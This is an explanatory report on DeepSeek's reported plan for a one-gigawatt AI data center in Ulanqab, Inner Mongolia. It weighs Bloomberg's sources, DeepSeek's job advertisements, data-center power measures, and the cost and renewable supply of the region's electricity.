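# DeepSeek's reported one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia

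## DeepSeek and the terms used for AI data centers

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company in Hangzhou that builds large language models and publishes its main ones for anyone to download. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wants to add one gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km northwest of Beijing. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that a one-gigawatt site would be far larger than any that a Chinese company now runs.

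### The company

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 out of the AI research unit of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates. Outside investors first bought into DeepSeek in 2026, and Liang still held 67.4% of the company that November, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). DeepSeek is usually described as having begun as a side project with access to the fund's cache of Nvidia processors, as in AFP's *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, rejected that description and were confident that DeepSeek had already invested more than $500 million in processors.

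Most people outside the field first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed close to the best American systems at an allegedly much lower cost, and American AI stocks fell, as Liu (2026) recounts in *China’s AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*. However, the $6 million quoted in headlines covered only processor time in the main training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Patel and colleagues put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

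DeepSeek's newest model in late 2026 is V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September and updated on 17 October. DeepSeek says the update improved benchmark scores and shortened outputs, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It uses only 8 billion of them to process each input token (a word or piece of a word) and 16 billion to generate each output token, as DeepSeek (2026) explained at the launch. This keeps the computation per token low, which keeps the price low. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists off-peak prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which double at peak hours. Even the more expensive V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at its preview in April, when Anthropic charged $25 for Claude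 Opus 4.6, according to Qu's *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*.

DeepSeek announced in September that it would send all V4-Pro requests to the newer Flash model, then retracted the plan, according to Yotta Labs. On 8 November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that a successor, V4.1-Pro, seemed to be in quiet testing. It cited one developer's private test, in which the V4-Pro service passed 32 of 50 tasks, compared with 24 for the August version. On 13 November, the release list beside DeepSeek's (2025) V3.2 notice still did not include V4.1-Pro.

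DeepSeek's models are slightly behind the best available. V4.1-Flash rivals Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on coding but trails it on hard reasoning, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. In April, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, as Investor.bg's *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив* reported from Bloomberg. In November, the investor Kai-Fu Lee put Anthropic six months ahead of Chinese open models, according to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*. DeepSeek has also lost its early lead within China. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) lists Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance as the companies that have challenged it.

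DeepSeek's reputation also rests on "open weights". Weights are a model's parameters after training, and anyone who has the files can run and adapt the model on their own machines. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable future models if it cannot show a margin of safety against grave risks. DeepSeek could still offer such a model through its website, running it on its own servers, so withholding the weights would require DeepSeek to provide more of the computing power itself.

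When V4-Pro came out in April, DeepSeek said that a shortage of computing power severely limited how many users the model could serve, Investor.bg reported. In late March its service had crashed for nearly 12 hours, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). 快科技 counted two more interruptions within one week in November and attributed them partly to rising use. DeepSeek is also hiring people to work on agents that would draft documents and operate a computer for a user, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek扩大AI代理团队招聘 加速布局自动化办公*. Agents tend to use many more tokens per task than a chatbot does.

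Whether DeepSeek ran data centers of its own before 2026 depends on what one counts. Ma's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* places it among China's "asset-light" technology companies. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 딥시크, V4 앞두고 내몽골行…중국 AI, 칩·데이터센터 전쟁 본격화* presents its hiring in Ulanqab as a turn away from dependence on outside cloud companies, but names none. But *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, describes a dedicated cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that dates from 2021. It justifies owning the cluster on the grounds that around two years of cloud rental can cost as much as buying it. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek "for the most part" ran its own data centers. They estimated that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the later Hopper generation, which it shared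 with High-Flyer and kept in more than one place.

These accounts are consistent if DeepSeek owned most of its servers and kept at least some of them in other companies' buildings. 凤凰网's *融了500亿，梁文锋开始大搞基建了* (2026) claimed in June that renting machine rooms was no longer enough for DeepSeek. This suggests such an arrangement, since a company can rent a room and still own every chip in it. DeepSeek therefore probably didn't rent all of its computing before 2026. Ulanqab would be the first site that DeepSeek plans and builds for itself, and it would be far larger than anything the company has run.

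### From the power line to the chip

A large data center takes electricity from the grid at high voltage, in China typically 110 or 220 kilovolts, because less energy is lost along the line. Transformers at the edge of the site lower the voltage for distribution between buildings, and smaller transformers near each hall lower it again to a few hundred volts. Batteries supply power during any interruption until backup generators start. The current then runs to racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. Inside each server, power supplies turn alternating current into direct current, and regulators beside the chips lower its voltage to roughly one volt. Each conversion loses a little energy as heat.

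Most of the power in an AI server goes to its accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The accelerators relevant here are Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Each server in DeepSeek's 2021 cluster held eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and drew about 2,500 watts. Nvidia rates that version of the A100 at 250 watts, so the eight GPUs account for about 2,000 watts, and the processors, memory and network card use the rest.

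Practically all of this electricity becomes heat, which the site must remove as fast as it is produced. Air or a liquid coolant carries the heat away from the chips. In cold enough weather, outdoor air can then remove it with little help from machinery. Otherwise the site needs chillers, large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity themselves. 量子位's *DeepSeek开招土木老哥* (2026) reported that DeepSeek advertised in June 2026 for an engineer to plan power, cooling, racks and networks for sites "from MW to GW".

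The industry measures the size of AI data centers in watts because the grid connection and cooling plant limit how much hardware can run at once, and both are slow to enlarge. A chip count goes out of date quickly, since a building lasts for decades but its owner may replace the accelerators every few years with models of quite different speed. Floor area is also a poor measure, because one rack of AI servers can draw as much power as many racks of ordinary ones.

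A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). It measures the rate of energy use, so a site that drew one gigawatt continuously would use 24 gigawatt-hours a day. It does not measure computing speed, which also depends on the hardware. An and colleagues compared DeepSeek's server with Nvidia's standard A100 server, the DGX. Both hold eight A100s, but DeepSeek's draws about 2,500 watts and the DGX draws 4,200. DeepSeek's server reached about 83% of the DGX's speed on matrix multiplication. One megawatt would run 400 of DeepSeek's servers or 238 of Nvidia's, and DeepSeek's would do about 40% more matrix multiplication in total.

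IT power is the part of a site's power that reaches chips, memory and networking, after cooling and losses have taken their share. The standard way to express that share is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = all the energy the data center uses ÷ the energy its computing equipment uses

The ideal PUE is 1.0, which would mean no power goes to cooling or losses. Data centers in Ulanqab can keep their PUE below 1.26 all year, according to China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'*. If the whole site draws one gigawatt at a PUE of exactly 1.26, about 794 MW (1,000 MW ÷ 1.26) goes to IT equipment and the other 206 MW to cooling and losses. China Daily puts most excellent data centers at around 1.8, which would leave about 556 MW for IT equipment. But 1.8 is high for a large new site, so Ulanqab's advantage is likely smaller than this comparison implies.

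The 794 MW figure assumes that "one gigawatt" is the total power the site draws from the grid. According to 凤凰网's Chinese version of Bloomberg's report, DeepSeek is adding one gigawatt of computing power, which could also mean one gigawatt of IT power. The site would then need 1,260 MW from the grid at the same PUE and could run about a quarter more equipment. A smaller complication is that PUE is usually an annual average. Cooling takes more than its average share on the hottest afternoon, when the site comes closest to the limit of its grid connection.

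These units allow a comparison with DeepSeek's earlier hardware. The A100 cluster had about 1,250 servers at 2,500 watts each, or 3.1 MW in total, excluding storage and network switches. The 50,000 Hopper chips that Patel and colleagues estimated would draw 64 MW at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the maximum Nvidia lists for its H100 server. That figure is generous, because many of the chips were probably a variant that draws less. The 794 MW in the example is about twelve times the 64 MW.

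### Memory and a common unit for chips

An accelerator can only work as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked in layers, right beside it. Models need a lot of HBM. V4.1-Flash, for example, may use only 16 billion parameters to write a token, but the next token may need different ones, so in practice all 552 billion have to be kept in memory near the accelerator. At one byte each, they take up 552 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 has 80. The model also needs HBM for the cache that stores what it has already read of a conversation, though DeepSeek cut that amount to a quarter of what the previous generation used. HBM supply also limits how many accelerators factories can make. In *DeepSeek將在內蒙古打造AI大數據中心 部署16萬片華為最先進晶片*, 許 attributes Huawei's limited production in 2026 to a shortage of components such as high-end memory.

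Because accelerators differ so much in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing speed. Patel and colleagues counted about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s among the 50,000 Hopper chips, and an H800 computes as fast as an H100. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, which by Nvidia's ratings have about 15% of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would add 4,500 H100e, bringing the total to roughly 24,500, about half the chip count. The conversion accounts only for arithmetic speed. Links between H800s are slower than those between H100s, a disadvantage when thousands of chips work on one job. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, so it performs better at answering users than the 15% figure suggests.

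### Training, inference and export controls

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by running enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through it and adjusting its weights a little each time. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. A training run can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks and nobody is waiting for a reply, so companies often put it in remote places with cheap land and electricity, while inference that has to respond quickly belongs nearer to cities, as an industry source told Ma.

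On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published inference data for V4.1-Flash running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators. Users' inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens, the length of a short book. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, after which the system produced 138 tokens a second for each user, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. In a note on these figures, Deutsche Bank's analysts were impressed by the economics of inference on Chinese chips, but held that large-scale pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, still depends on leading foreign hardware, as 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%* reported.

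Export controls restrict China's access to that hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to China, and it has tightened the rules several times. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and Nvidia later designed the H800 and H20 to comply with successive versions of them. The US government can also restrict individual companies. On 23 November 2026 it barred Nvidia's partner Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba from receiving American exports without a licence, 鉅亨網 reported. Some restricted chips have still reached China. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model in mainland China on Blackwell, then Nvidia's most advanced chip, apparently in breach of the rules.

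## What Bloomberg reported and what supports it

Bloomberg published its story about DeepSeek and Ulanqab on 30 July 2026. The date appears in the original's web address, which ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) links to. InfoMoney's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026) appeared under Bloomberg's byline that afternoon in Brazil. Many Asian accounts give 31 July because it was already morning in China when 凤凰网 published its summary about two hours later.

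### The claims and their sources

凤凰网's summary gives the fullest account of who told Bloomberg what. Lenta.ru's *DeepSeek построит гигантский дата-центр во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) also includes the attribution for the leasing plan.

| Claim | Bloomberg's source |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek wants to add one gigawatt of computing in Ulanqab | People familiar with the plans |
| It will build its own site and also lease capacity from other companies | People familiar with the plans |
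| It is pushing to have at least some of the computing running by the end of 2027 or early 2028 | Two people familiar with the plans |
| More than a dozen companies plan projects in Ulanqab | A third party's list of local government approvals |
| New hires will help build a gigawatt data center campus | A DeepSeek job advertisement |
| The choice of chips is unclear | None |

DeepSeek had not replied to Bloomberg's request for comment when the story came out. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* noted in August that the company had not announced the project. DeepSeek still had not done so by early December, and no land record or approval in its name had become public.

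"People familiar with the plans" could be employees, investors, suppliers or local officials, who would know different things. According to ServerNews, DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares to the public, so someone on the financial side might have heard an ambitious version of the plan. The summaries give a source count only for the date.

The list of approvals is the only documentary source from outside the company, but Bloomberg used it for the other firms' projects. Bloomberg would surely have mentioned an entry for DeepSeek, which would have been the best evidence in the story. The lack of any mention suggests that DeepSeek had no approval under its own name in July. This is only weak evidence against the project, because Chinese technology companies often work through local subsidiaries with unrelated names. For example, *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (刘, 2026) reports that ByteDance owns a company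 called 雁北知微科技 in the city, which a search for "ByteDance" would miss.

The date is a target for only part of the capacity, and none of the summaries gives a date for the full gigawatt. The Energy Mag gave the target as "by the end of 2027", omitting the few extra months that Bloomberg's sources allowed.

### What the gigawatt includes

Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) relayed the English wording that DeepSeek is looking to add "1 gigawatt worth of compute", which leaves open whether the gigawatt includes the leased capacity. ServerNews treats the gigawatt as DeepSeek's own campus, with leased capacity in addition, as does 陳's *中美搶攻AI算力高地！彭博：DeepSeek計畫在內蒙古建一座1GW級AI資料中心*. 刘 instead describes about one gigawatt of new capacity that DeepSeek would obtain by building and leasing in parallel.

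The first reading seems somewhat more likely because Bloomberg compared a one-gigawatt data center with the largest facilities that Chinese companies run, and that comparison makes most sense if the gigawatt is one site. However, "add" would also be a natural word for a total across several buildings. 凤凰网 calls the leased part "additional capacity", which could mean additional to the gigawatt or to the new buildings. It also doesn't say in its summary that the leased capacity is in Ulanqab.

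If DeepSeek split the gigawatt evenly between its own buildings and rented ones, its own site would have 500 MW. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers partly through satellite images, estimates in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* that a campus in the city owned by the data center operator VNET already has 221 MW of IT power. It expects that campus to reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. DeepSeek's own site might therefore not be the largest in Ulanqab, let alone far larger than any other in China.

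It is also unclear whether the gigawatt is site power or IT power. "Worth of compute" suggests IT power, but journalists rarely make the distinction, and descriptions of Ulanqab use both measures. 刘 put the city's contracts at the end of June at more than 10 GW of IT load. Goldman Sachs counted about 12.5 GW of data center commitments for the same month, according to 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026). The two figures would be consistent if Goldman counted site power and the PUE was about 1.25, but they may cover different contracts.

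One Chinese account, *DeepSeek们下一场战争，在这座五线小城悄悄开打* (2026), gives the planned center a "total power" of one gigawatt. 凤凰网科技 published it after a visit to the city in August. The wording would settle what the gigawatt measures if it came from DeepSeek or a planning document, but the article gives no source for the figure. The writer probably took Bloomberg's number and added the word "total".

### DeepSeek's job advertisements

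The best evidence from DeepSeek itself is its recruitment, which began more than three months before Bloomberg's July story. In April the company advertised two posts in Ulanqab, the first it had offered outside Hangzhou and Beijing. They were for a senior operations engineer and a senior delivery manager, and paid 15,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, according to etnet's *DeepSeek或內蒙建數據中心，首招烏蘭察布工作崗位* (2026).

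The operations engineer would monitor, diagnose and tune servers and network equipment, and DeepSeek preferred people who had already run clusters of AI accelerators. The delivery manager would take data center projects from initial approval through construction and handover to operation, according to the advertisement quoted by 盧 in *內媒：DeepSeek向算力基建延伸 月薪¥30k聘人去內蒙古｢守機房｣*. The delivery manager job suggests that DeepSeek intended to build. But an operations engineer needs servers to look after, and April 2026 was about twenty months before the earliest date Bloomberg's sources gave for the new site. DeepSeek therefore probably already had machines in someone else's building in Ulanqab, or expected to have some there soon.

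CnTechPost concluded from the April posts alone that DeepSeek was planning to build a data center in the region. Xu (2026), in *Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, wrote more cautiously that DeepSeek was "evidently growing its data center presence" there. Xu had previously assumed the company kept its machines mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing. Xu also credited Bloomberg with reporting the hiring, which DeepSeek's advertisement then corroborated.

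The first mention of gigawatts came in June, when DeepSeek advertised for a planning engineer to work on sites "from MW to GW". The job was in Hangzhou, according to 东方财富网's *新信号！DeepSeek招人 将建设GW级数据中心？* (2026), and the advertisement, as 量子位 reproduced it, does not mention Ulanqab. The engineer would write design standards, choose equipment and plan capacity with design institutes and builders. 量子位 inferred that DeepSeek had reached early planning, which fits those duties well.

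The reference to gigawatts is weaker evidence than the duties, because DeepSeek put it in the part of the advertisement that sells the job to applicants. DeepSeek also promised there that the engineer's decisions could affect tens of thousands of GPUs and hundreds of thousands of servers. An AI server usually holds several GPUs, so an AI data center would normally have more GPUs than servers. DeepSeek was presumably trying to impress applicants rather than describe a design.

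On 25 June DeepSeek published a notice with 33 openings and said it would at least double the size of every department. The openings included data center construction jobs in Ulanqab, according to 凤凰网科技. By the end of July DeepSeek had also published the advertisement that Bloomberg cited, for a job working directly on AI infrastructure, including the construction of a gigawatt campus. The job could be in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia.

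In August DeepSeek advertised for a whole data center team in the same three places, covering planning, construction, testing and operations. TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists fields from electrical and civil engineering to heating and ventilation, and describes sites from megawatt rooms to gigawatt campuses. Ma took the notice as a sign that the company was expanding into computing infrastructure. Beijing Daily's *DeepSeek，为何要招土木人才？* (2026) quotes the notice as comparing AI computing clusters with the railways, power grids and internet of earlier generations. The August notice is so similar to the one Bloomberg described that they may be the same document, so counting them as two separate confirmations would be a mistake.

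For *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, published by Epoch AI, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) studied six Chinese AI companies and found a DeepSeek posting for data center operations in Inner Mongolia. They argue that a company has to reveal something true about its plans to attract people with the right skills. DeepSeek would gain little from advertising for engineers to live in Ulanqab if it had no work for them there. But Wu and colleagues could not tell from the postings how far Chinese companies had moved away from Nvidia, since that would take figures on how much computing each company has and how it uses it.

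The same limit applies to Ulanqab. DeepSeek's advertisements show where it wants staff, what it wants them to do, and that it is thinking about gigawatt sites. They do not establish that it has land, a grid connection or an order for chips, or that it filled the posts. One advertisement mentioned a gigawatt campus and jobs in Inner Mongolia, but it also offered the work in two other cities, and none of the published descriptions of the text puts the campus in Ulanqab. The claim of one gigawatt in that city therefore depends on Bloomberg's sources, as do the leasing plan and the target date.

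### Signs that DeepSeek is already in the city

Officials in Ulanqab were naming DeepSeek before Bloomberg's July story. According to 刘, an article on the city government's website said that DeepSeek's arrival was not an isolated case, and on 6 May the site cited the job advertisement. The city's big data bureau also lists DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among the companies with large-model training projects there. 刘 concluded that DeepSeek had been in Ulanqab for some time and had more likely used other companies' server rooms.

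The bureau's list is useful because it comes from neither DeepSeek nor Bloomberg, although city officials have a reason to advertise a famous tenant. The 6 May item adds nothing because it relies on DeepSeek's own advertisement. The list is consistent with the April search for an operations engineer, and it would explain why Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek wanted to "add" computing. It is not evidence that the data center is one gigawatt, because a training project could occupy a single rented hall.

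The business news service Caixin Global makes a stronger claim in its summary of an article about Ulanqab, which lists DeepSeek with Alibaba, Huawei and Apple among the companies that "have built computing infrastructure there". Caixin labels this summary as AI-generated and for reference only. 東洋経済オンライン's *｢AIデータセンター｣が中国･内モンゴルの草原地帯に集積する背景* appears to be the Japanese version of the article. It opens with the same contrast between the heat outside and the climate of the server rooms, and gives the same total of 84 contracted projects. It describes what DeepSeek and the other companies have done as 進出, which means moving into a place or a market. A company can do that by renting a hall, without building anything. The Japanese text was written for publication and the summary was not, so "built" is probably an error in the summary.

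Reporters who visited the city have not cleared this up. CNN saw the names of Huawei, the video platform Kuaishou and VNET on buildings in October, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. These were only examples, and a tenant may have no sign on its building. In November, CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* listed DeepSeek with Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, but the listing does not identify a construction site.

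### How the story spread

The most substantial new detail after July came in early September, when people familiar with the matter put the number of Huawei chips for the site at 160,000 or more. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says DeepSeek "is building" the data center, whereas Bloomberg had described plans. The difference may reflect progress over the summer or just looser wording. The September sources are also anonymous and could include some of the people who spoke to Bloomberg, so their account is not necessarily independent confirmation.

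Most other accounts repeat one of these two reports. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, combined Bloomberg's story with a job advertisement and quoted experts on China's advantages, but offered no official confirmation. Beijing Daily took the notice from DeepSeek's website and the one-gigawatt figure from media reports. Data center directories have also copied the claim. Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, for example, lists a planned one-gigawatt site with Bloomberg's target date and no public location.

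In the September article that 虎嗅网 republished, IT时报 counted twelve computing projects that companies had signed in Ulanqab in August. Five of these had a combined planned capacity of 6.3 GW. DeepSeek was not among the companies it named, and the article called DeepSeek's project rumoured. This is only mild evidence against the project, since the count was incomplete and covered a single month. Some of the signatories, such as VNET, rent space to other companies, so DeepSeek's leased capacity could be inside one of their projects.

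Details changed as outlets copied one another. ServerNews wrongly placed Ulanqab northeast of Beijing. 快科技's headline, *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026), claimed that Liang Wenfeng had spent 40 billion yuan in the city. The article itself gives this sum as the nominal price of the chips, which matches 160,000 chips at the quoted price of 250,000 yuan each. Nobody has reported that DeepSeek has paid it.

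Day.Az's *DeepSeek построит гигантский дата-центр* (2026), published in November, is almost word for word the text that Lenta.ru published on 30 July, and it credits Lenta.ru and Bloomberg. It adds no new facts, and Bloomberg does not appear to have published a newer report on the site. Later that month, Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI* raised the figure to "at least 1 GW" without citing a source. The "at least" may have come from the September report, where it described the number of chips. In December, Pravda.ru's *Мороз и ветер стали союзниками в степи* (2026) repeated the chip report and mistakenly gave the project's size in gigabytes of energy instead of gigawatts.

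## Why Ulanqab: electricity, cold air and distance from Beijing

DeepSeek has not explained its interest in Ulanqab, but companies already there have given their reasons. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data center in the city, called low electricity prices the most decisive factor, according to Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told Olcott and Wu that the company had considered several places and chose Ulanqab for its electricity prices and short distance to Beijing (*الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات*, 2026).

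### What the electricity would cost

A site that drew one gigawatt around the clock would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Caixin Global puts Ulanqab's electricity price at 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kWh, so the annual bill would be about 2.6 to 3.1 billion yuan. At the 0.358 yuan that Olcott and Wu give, it would be slightly over 3.1 billion. A real site would pay less because its servers would not all run at full power all year. At an average load of 80%, the bill would be about 2.1 to 2.5 billion yuan.

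Caixin Global also reported that the low price can save a one-gigawatt data center 5 billion yuan a year. The figure seems to come from Wang, who told Chen that a center would save that much compared with unnamed "other cities". Saving 5 billion yuan on 8.76 billion kWh requires a price difference of 0.57 yuan per kWh, so electricity in those cities would have to cost about 0.87 to 0.92 yuan per kWh.

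That is higher than most published prices. Olcott and Wu report averages above 0.60 yuan in many Chinese cities and about 0.80 in Beijing. Inner Mongolia Daily estimated that electricity for the same amount of computing costs 30–40% less in Ulanqab than in the eastern coastal provinces, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *89个数据中心进驻乌兰察布 耗水惊人恐加剧水荒*. Only one estimate supports a bigger saving. In Xinhua's *Prairie wind propels green computing power development in north China*, a data center manager in Hohhot, the regional capital, said electricity costs there were about two-thirds lower than in Beijing. The table shows the annual saving in each case, assuming a price of 0.35 yuan in Ulanqab.

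| Place compared with Ulanqab | Price there (yuan per kWh) | Saving on 8.76 billion kWh (yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eastern coastal provinces, from the 30–40% estimate | 0.50–0.58 | 1.3–2.0 billion |
| Many Chinese cities | 0.60 | 2.2 billion |
| Beijing | 0.80 | 3.9 billion |
| Price that Wang's claim requires | 0.92 | 5.0 billion |
| Beijing, from the Hohhot manager's estimate | 1.05 | 6.1 billion |

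The 5 billion yuan figure is therefore too high for Chinese cities in general, and 2 to 4 billion yuan is a better estimate based on electricity prices alone. But 5 billion could be right for Beijing if Wang included the cost of cooling. A one-gigawatt site with a PUE of 1.2 runs about 833 MW of computing equipment. Running the same equipment in Beijing, at 0.80 yuan per kWh and a PUE of about 1.38, would cost 5 billion yuan more, and a PUE of 1.38 is believable for an ordinary data center.

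The price is low mainly because western Inner Mongolia generates more electricity than it can use or export. In June the region had 117 GW of wind turbines and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal. David Fishman, an energy analyst at the Lantau Group, told Olcott and Wu that its local surplus may be the largest in the world. Western Inner Mongolia also has its own grid, Mengxi, separate from State Grid, the national company that serves most of China. The authorities have let some projects there build power stations that connect directly to data centers, which avoids transmission fees.

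Policy also keeps the price of electricity down, but it can change. Inner Mongolia's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) promised data centers stable, low-cost electricity and encouraged them to sign multi-year contracts with wind and solar producers. But the regional government had withdrawn electricity subsidies in 2022 to comply with central directives, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025). Caixin Global's *How to Balance Deployment of Power-Hungry Data Centers?* (2025) cited prices as low as 0.26 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia. A one-gigawatt site would save almost 800 million yuan a year by paying 0.26 yuan instead of 0.35.

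### Whether the region has enough

Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kWh of electricity in 2025 and is expected to use about 9 billion in 2026, according to a Xinhua report in Global Times. Running at full load for a year, DeepSeek's site would use about twice the 2025 total and almost as much as the 2026 forecast. That forecast looks reasonable, since Caixin Global reported that the industry used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier.

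Chen Zhigang, deputy director of Ulanqab's development and reform commission, told Xinhua that there is room for about 10 GW of wind and solar power around a "zero-carbon" industrial park that the city is planning. The wind and solar farms would generate more than 30 billion kWh a year, which Chen said is enough to cover future increases in electricity demand.

Chen's assurance is true for the next few years but probably not for everything companies have promised to build. Thirty billion kWh would run 3.4 one-gigawatt sites at full load for a year. An executive told Olcott and Wu that companies have committed to about 15 GW in Ulanqab, which would use 131 billion kWh a year if all of it ran at full power. The assurance therefore depends on much of that capacity being built late or not at all, or on other sources of electricity.

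### How wind and solar reach a data center

China requires new data centers in its national computing hubs, which include Inner Mongolia, to get more than 80% of their annual electricity from renewable sources. They can connect directly to those sources or buy green certificates, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*.

A direct connection is a dedicated line from a wind or solar farm to the data center. A green certificate records that a renewable producer has generated 1,000 kWh. A data center that buys one can count that electricity as its own consumption, even if the power it takes from the grid comes from a coal plant. A one-gigawatt site at full load would need to cover 7.0 billion kWh a year in one of these ways, or buy about seven million certificates if it had no direct connection. Because the rule applies to the year as a whole, the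 site could run on coal power through a calm night and still comply.

Enforcement has been light so far. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, made 80% a minimum to be exceeded in *关于促进可再生能源绿色电力证书市场高质量发展的意见* (2025). But under its *关于2025年可再生能源电力消纳责任权重及有关事项的通知* (2025), it only monitored data centers' shares of renewable power that year, while it assessed aluminium smelters on theirs. New rules that took effect on 1 August 2026 provide for assessing major energy users. Han (2026) reported in *可再生能源消费新规公布 8月1日起施行* that officials had not yet decided which industries to assess or how strictly.

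Centrin Data, a data center operator, already has a 16-kilometer line connecting its servers in Ulanqab directly to 300 MW of wind and solar. The servers can also draw on 45 MW of battery storage and the public grid. Centrin expects to use 848 million kWh of the wind and solar power a year, according to Global Times' *Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub*. At the same output per megawatt, DeepSeek would need about 2.5 GW of wind and solar, a quarter of the resources that Chen described, to supply 80% of a one-gigawatt site's electricity.

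The central government's energy plan for 2026–2030 supports these connections for data centers and encourages industrial parks to share them among several users, Pan and Baptista reported for Reuters. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Damien Ma (2026) argues that Beijing wants computing to absorb wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. In the first half of 2026, China wasted enough renewable electricity to power Mexico for a year, according to estimates that CNN cited and Antena 3 relayed.

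Ulanqab's planned park would follow the shared model, in which the government develops the wind and solar farms, runs the park as a single unit on the grid and distributes the power to the data centers inside. Officials told Xinhua that more than 80% of the park's electricity would come directly from renewables. That is ambitious, because Caixin Global reported in 2025 that direct supply with storage could cover up to 40% of a large data center's needs. To reach 80%, the park would need wind and solar capacity far above its average load, as well as a lot of storage. In *When power meets computing*, Tian and Jiang found that storage is still expensive, that approvals for direct lines are often slow, and that some projects in Gansu province cannot sell their surplus, which hurts their finances.

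### When the wind drops

On a calm night, solar panels produce nothing and wind turbines very little. Batteries can fill a short gap. If DeepSeek had storage in the same proportion as Centrin, its 2.5 GW of wind and solar would come with about 370 MW of batteries, enough to power just over a third of the site until they ran down. Powering the whole site through one windless day would take 24 GWh of storage. For gaps longer than a few hours, the data center would rely on the grid, where coal plants supply most of the power that operators can turn up on demand.

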